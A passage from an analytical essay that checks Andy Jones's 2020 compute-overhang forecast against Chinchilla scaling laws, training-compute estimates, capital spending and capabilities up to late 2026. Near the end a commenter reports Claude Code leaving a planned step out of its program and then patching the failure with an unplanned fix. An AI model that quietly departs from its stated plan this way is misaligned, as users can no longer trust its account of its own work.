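where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite text. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their data.

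Training compute C is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget a developer can only increase N by reducing D. Substituting D = C / 6N and minimising the loss gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are roughly equal, both exponents are about one half, so a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training text. Hoffmann and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models.

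Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the industry's habit of enlarging its models while keeping the amount of text constant. OpenAI, for example, trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, each on the same 300 billion tokens. That was 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest version and fewer than two for the largest.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had over seven times as many parameters and used about one and a half times the training compute. So parameter count can be a poor guide to a model's performance even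 when the model uses all its parameters on every token.

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the figure is better understood as a calibration from real training runs than as a neat consequence of the fitted formula. The best ratio also depends on the training text, and *Chinchilla Scaling* cites later work in which it was lower for higher-quality data. Google published PaLM the month after the Chinchilla paper, too late to benefit from it. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but by the new rule its compute would have suited a model with about 144 billion.

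The rule also removed the main technical objection to Jones's essay, the breakdown that Kaplan and colleagues had predicted. Under the rule, ten times the compute makes both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger, so no shortage of text develops as models grow. The reader who had argued that data would be the limiting factor was right that GPT-3's successors would need much more text. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on too little text, and the model had not come close to exhausting what can be learned from language.

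For Jones's claim that data was plentiful, the news was less good. If D is 20N, then C is 120N², and the best size for any budget follows directly:

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175bn | 0.3tn |
| GPT-3's compute under the new rule | 3.1 × 10^23 | 51bn | 1tn |
| 100x | 3.1 × 10^25 | 510bn | 10tn |
| 1,000x | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6tn | 32tn |

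Jones had estimated that a 1,000x model would need 10 trillion tokens, which turned out to be the requirement for a 100x model. He was right that the number of tokens should grow with the square root of compute. But he started from the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, less than a third of what it should have had, so his estimate was too low by the same factor.

Thirty-two trillion tokens is roughly 24 trillion words. Jones had estimated that the world's books contain more than 10 trillion words, so books alone might no longer be enough, and much of the rest would have to come from the web. His confidence about data therefore looks somewhat hasty, though enough text may still have been available. Chinchilla had used only about 1.4 trillion tokens.

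The smaller models did help with another of Jones's concerns, the cost of running them. A 1,000x model with 1.6 trillion parameters would be only about nine times the size of GPT-3, and on his other assumptions, generating a page would cost around two cents instead of $2.

Under the rule, the model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens and nearly four million times GPT-3's compute, far beyond any budget that Jones had considered.

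### The LessWrong review

Every year LessWrong's users review posts that are at least a year old. The organisers' announcement, *2020 Review*, suggested questions such as "Did the speculation check out?" and invited authors to say what they would have done differently. Voting on the posts of 2020 was due to end on 25 January 2022, two days before the earlier of Jones's two possible deadlines.

The 2020 Review would have been a good occasion to assess Jones's post, but nobody reviewed it. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts, and only the 121 that received at least one written review went forward to the final vote, so Jones's post was not ranked. Vaniver's *2020 Review Article*, a survey of the posts with enough votes, also leaves it out, although it covers several others on closely related subjects.

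The post went unreviewed despite having plenty of readers. By 2025 it had 266 points, compared with 215 for Ajeya Cotra's "Draft report on AI timelines", which came first among the site's most established voters. A single review would have been enough to put the post to a vote, so the lack of one does not show that the community had judged Jones wrong. Jones had already answered most of the organisers' questions in his comment of April 2021, but a comment did not count as a review.

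### Other meanings of "overhang"

"Measuring hardware overhang", another post in Vaniver's survey, was published by hippke nine days after Jones's essay and uses "overhang" differently. Hippke applied modern methods to older hardware to see how much earlier people could have had the same results. In that case, people lacked a better algorithm. Jones thought the algorithm already existed and that companies failed to use it at scale because they did not believe in it.

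Chinchilla is closer to hippke's kind of overhang. When DeepMind trained Gopher in late 2020, it already had enough compute for a much better model but hadn't found the right balance between model size and the amount of training text. Jones had looked for unused capability in company budgets, but some of it was available at no extra cost by changing how models were trained.

Another LessWrong writer defined a compute overhang more broadly, as the chance that somebody finds an algorithm for transformative AI before developers have scaled up as far as they already could. This covers Jones's case, in which existing methods would be enough with less effort than the Manhattan Project, as well as cases that depend on a new discovery. Gwern used "neural net overhang" to mean something else, the spare capacity to run copies of a model after training it. In March 2023 a LessWrong post called "Taboo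 'compute overhang'" advised writers to say what they meant without using the term, which had at least four meanings.

By then, people were also using the word "overhang" in arguments about policy. If governments stopped companies from training larger models for several years, chipmakers might go on producing chips and researchers might go on improving algorithms. When the pause ended, a developer could use all of this at once, and AI might advance in one dangerous leap instead of a series of smaller steps. Some people conclude that a pause would do more harm than good. Everybody would know about this kind of overhang, and it would end when the rules changed, whereas the one Jones described existed only because companies had failed to notice it and would end when somebody with a large budget changed their mind.

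In May 2024 the argument was common enough to prompt a rebuttal on LessWrong, "Against 'argument from overhang risk'". Critics of the argument say that progress in AI is itself a reason to build chips, so a pause would also slow the accumulation of hardware. They point to companies trying to build or restart nuclear power plants for their data centres, which suggests that supply follows demand closely. They also say that a pause slows AI directly, while the overhang is a side effect. The overhang could outweigh the direct slowdown, but they think anyone who claims it would should show this with numbers for a particular proposal.

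In a later discussion, one commenter suggested a case in which the overhang would matter. Governments might agree to a pause only after AI had put huge numbers of people out of work. By then AI might be close to automating AI research, and a small improvement in algorithms could be enough to make a limit on compute ineffective. A critic replied that this was improbable because it required several things to be true together. Mass unemployment would have to be by far the most likely cause of a pause, and the AI that caused it would have to be almost able to do AI research on its own. The pause would also have to last long enough for chips to pile up, yet end before safety researchers had made useful progress. The first commenter still thought the two claims about unemployment were likely, but was much less confident about the timing.

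## From GPT-4 to the end of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, nearly 32 months after Jones's post. The company has never disclosed the model's training compute, but Epoch AI estimated it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the likely hardware and the length of the run. That is 67 times GPT-3's total, or about two-thirds of Jones's 100x.

### Reaching 100x and 1,000x

All the compute figures in this table are outside estimates from Epoch AI, which also grades its confidence in most of them.

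| Model | Developer | Announced | Months after the post | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 32 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 40 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | Low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 48 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 | High |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 55 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 | High |
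| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 59 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | Not graded |

Google was probably the first company past 100x. But the compute estimate for Gemini rests partly on the model's test scores, and estimates made from scores alone are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put Gemini below 100x. Llama 3.1 is a safer choice because Meta published its size and the amount of text it was trained on, so its compute can be calculated by multiplying them. Jones had named both Google and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2020.

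Grok-3 was the first model Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, part of Epoch AI's database, bases its estimate on how long xAI trained the model on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. However, xAI also said that Grok-3 took about ten times the compute of Grok-2. Ten times the estimate for Grok-2 is 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP, just under 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. In July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of.

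At the average rate of growth since 2020, about fivefold a year, compute would have reached 100x in just under three years and 1,000x in a little over four. The actual models reached those levels slightly later. If companies had suddenly recognized an overhang, compute should have jumped above the trend, but there is no such jump in these figures.

Even these estimates may be too high. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the curve of Anthropic's falling pretraining loss (a model's loss before any further training) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26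 FLOP, which is about 320 times the compute used for GPT-3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Kaplan also said outsiders had long overestimated the compute behind the biggest models.

In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be exceptions that used more compute. He guessed that Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to 1,000x. backslashN was more worried about the smaller runs. Several proposed international agreements on AI depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and would work less well if a small, unmonitored cluster could train a frontier model.

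### Why compute understates the change

Jones's arithmetic held algorithmic efficiency fixed, but in practice developers kept finding ways to get more from the same compute.

To measure this, researchers have to compare models from different years, which is hard because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the problem by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, to a single formula:

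score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken some of the same tests, the formula can place two models on one scale even if those two have no test in common. The formula treats capability as a single number, which its creators admit is a simplification.

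With all the models on one scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to match an older model falls by a factor of about six each year. Earlier estimates were around three. Over six years, a threefold annual reduction compounds to a factor of about 730, and a sixfold reduction to about 47,000.

Patel and Han (2026) found a much lower figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took the published training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain, or about 44-fold together. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, less than a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that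 many improvements help small models little but big models a lot. The experiment also covered only pretraining.

So nobody can say with any precision how much compute GPT-3's methods would need to match a 2026 model. But even the lowest estimate, a 44-fold gain in six years, is nearly a doubling every year. Two years at that rate would make GPT-4's 67x increase in compute worth more than 200x with GPT-3's methods. On a generous reading of Jones's prediction, which counts what the compute achieved rather than how much was used, GPT-4 was the 100x model.

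Developers now add reinforcement learning to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan gives almost identical pretraining losses for three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of an index built with Ho and colleagues' method. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Since April 2024, the best score on the public version of the index has risen almost twice as fast as before, which Epoch AI links to reinforcement learning and the "reasoning" models it produced. Brown and colleagues had suspected in 2020 that text prediction alone would need to be supplemented in this way.

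### What persuaded the companies to spend

Jones wrote that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each had capital spending of about $20bn a year. The figures below for years up to 2024 come from the companies' annual reports, and the forecasts for 2026 come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Capital spending, $bn | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 22 | 31 | 32 | 53 | 195–205 |
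| Amazon | 40 | 64 | 53 | 83 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 15 | 24 | 28 | 44 | 170 |

Microsoft's figures up to 2024 are for years ending in June and exclude equipment on finance leases, which somewhat exaggerates its increase. Even so, the three companies' combined capital spending was forecast to reach about $590bn, up from about $78bn in 2020 and nearly ten times the $60bn Jones had assumed.

GPT-3 had no obvious effect on these numbers. Spending rose by about $41bn between 2020 and 2022, but Amazon accounted for more than half of the increase, and it was building data centres as well as warehouses for people shopping online during the pandemic. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the combined total fell slightly in 2023 as Amazon cut back.

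Nvidia's accounts are clearer evidence, because its data-centre business mostly sells chips for AI. Its quarterly sales were $1.8bn in the summer of 2020 and only about twice that in the quarter to January 2023. Nine months later they had quadrupled to $14.5bn. Other companies bought these chips too, and higher prices explain some of the increase, but the timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT drove up demand.

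GPT-3 was still partly responsible for the scale-up that followed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the first model near 100x GPT-3's scale, in August 2022. That was three months before the release of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted it. GPT-3 convinced researchers, especially at OpenAI, that scaling up was worthwhile. The executives Jones expected to respond to GPT-3 acted only after ChatGPT had attracted millions of users.

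Training a single model also never came close to using up the budgets. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training the most advanced models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the new money went instead to experiments, ordinary cloud computing and running models for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

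### How the other constraints turned out

| Constraint | Jones's view in 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | Possibly serious, and slow to solve | Solved at the scale he feared by 2024 |
| Chip supply | Hard to expand within months | Expanded within months, once customers paid |
| Sequence length | Fixable, perhaps not within months | Novel-length by 2023 |
| Commoditization | Unlikely to matter soon | Steep price falls, but the leading labs kept growing |
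| Inference cost | $2 a page at 1,000x, not a barrier | About one cent a page |
| Data | Surprising if it held anyone back | Enough text so far, with quality mattering more than expected |

Jones had worried about connecting 500,000 V100s. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had more computing power than that with only 100,000 H100s, each about eight times as fast as a V100. Companies solved the networking problem partly by buying faster chips, so they had fewer to connect. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has since doubled every seven months. If that pace has held, the largest site now has the computing power of more than a million H100s.

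Jones was too pessimistic about both the chip supply in 2020 and its later growth. The last quarterly figure he could have seen for Nvidia's data-centre sales was $1.1bn. GPT-3's $5m of chips was less than half a percent of that, not 1%, so a single project 100 times larger would have taken under half a quarter's sales. In the quarter reported in November 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8bn, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth". Data-centre sales were therefore roughly $108bn, more than 90 times the 2020 figure. Nvidia is also no longer the only large supplier. The computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped by the manufacturer Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. There may still be a shortage, because demand for running models appears to be growing much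 faster than the capacity to run them.

The limit on sequence length took longer than months to overcome, but not much longer. In May 2023 Anthropic extended Claude's window to 100,000 tokens, enough for a short novel, and in February 2024 Google announced a Gemini model that could take a million, almost 500 times GPT-3's window.

Jones was right that running costs would not hold anyone back. xAI charged $15 per million output tokens for Grok-3, a model of about the size he had in mind. At that price, a 500-word page of about 670 tokens cost one cent, 200 times less than Jones's figure of $2. Reasoning models also write a lot of working that the customer pays for. If they wrote ten tokens of working for each token of the answer, the page would cost 11 cents.

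His doubts about commoditization have held up less clearly. Competition quickly drives down the price of last year's abilities, though customers will pay a lot for the newest ones. Meta let anyone download Llama 3.1 405B, so a model that Jones had expected to cost up to $1bn was free within four years of his post. Most Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) summarises research that found the price of a given level of AI performance falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. But *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30bn to $105bn in the first eight months of 2026.

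Data has not run out. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and in 2025 Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, including some text written by other models. That is more than the 32 trillion needed for a 1,000x model under the Chinchilla rule. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens. Under the rule, the data needed grows as the square root of compute, so that stock would be enough for a model at nearly 90,000x. Jones missed how much the choice of text would matter. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data was worth over three times as much as better models.

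### Are models at this scale better than people?

Jones expected investment to keep growing if a model at 1,000x was obviously better than people at a wide range of economic work, and progress to slow if it was not.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026). None of the six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. These are demanding research tasks from one organisation, and plenty of paid work is easier, but an obviously superior model ought to stand out on work of this sort.

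In mathematics, by contrast, AI has produced results that few human mathematicians could match. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts". In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the major open problems in topology. Its proof of the main result is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to GeekRadar's "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (December 2026).

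So models are better than nearly everyone at some very hard work but worse than a competent employee at some ordinary office work. Jones's question did not allow for such uneven abilities. Counting efficiency gains, today's models are equivalent to GPT-3 scaled up by well over 1,000x and still do not clearly pass his test, which makes the result less favourable to him.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft spent $180bn on buildings and equipment in 2024, even though OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was still below an annual rate of $7.5bn at the end of that year. That revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 to reach a rate of $30bn. Jones had doubted that markets could put $1tn into a single model, and they have not. But total AI capital spending was approaching $1tn when Epoch AI examined it in 2026, and private companies, not governments, were paying for most of it.

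The slowdown Jones hoped for briefly seemed to have arrived. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at about 200x by Epoch AI's estimate, and many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the disappointment added to doubts about scaling that had been growing since the previous autumn. But reinforcement learning was already providing another way to improve models, and capabilities kept improving without much larger pretraining runs.

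Jones's most extreme path began with a model that could design better algorithms and hardware. AI now does some of this work. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimated that engineers worked about 1.6 times as fast with AI, but that AI progress overall was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power and other kinds of labour. Faisal reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concern about AI that improves itself. The world economy is growing at about 3% a year, while doubling in four years would require 19%.

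### Horses, and another overhang

Jones became one of the first researchers Anthropic hired. In the summer of 2025 he closed a small workshop with a five-minute talk, which he posted that December as *Horses*. In it, he argues that steady technical progress can have sudden effects. Steam engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and for a long time this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

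His second example is chess. Computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. Jones says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. By the standard Elo formula, a reversal that large requires a gain of about 760 points, which would take 15 years at the rate he gives. That is still short compared with the 40 years over which he traces the improvement.

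The third example is Jones's own job. In 2024 he and other early employees answered about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of his cost. This is one task at a company that makes the tool, and people ask more questions when asking is easy. Jones also says that answering questions was only part of his work. But he was describing a change he had seen, not extrapolating as he did in 2020.

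Jones also explains the surprise differently in the talk. In 2020 he expected capability to jump because companies would suddenly start spending. By 2025 he described investment as growing steadily, doubling every year or so, and placed the sudden change at the point when a machine became as good as a person. This fits the record of training compute better than his original argument did. If he is right, a result like Epoch AI's is less reassuring, because a model that falls somewhat short of an employee might not do so for long.

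A few weeks after Jones posted the talk, a LessWrong user cited his 2020 essay in a post titled *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* It began with a claim by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that he could be ten times more powerful as a programmer if he learned to combine the past year's tools properly. In October he had still called such tools' output "slop". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said it had written every line of the 259 sets of changes he made in 30 days. The post noted that Cherny had an interest in promoting his own product and that many of his changes may have been small.

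In this kind of overhang, anyone can already rent the model, but people lack the skill to use it. One commenter agreed, and found that simply telling Claude Code to review its own work improved the results considerably. He thought organisations were a bigger obstacle than individuals, because they had designed their routines for a world without AI agents. Another commenter had asked Claude Code for code to restore a user's session after a lost connection. It included the right step in its plan but left it out of the program, then tried to patch the failure with a fix that wasn't in the plan.

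The post also asked how the world could fail to have superhuman programmers by the end of 2026. Its author later worked out that, on the existing trend, AI would not reliably finish month-long programming tasks until April 2029.
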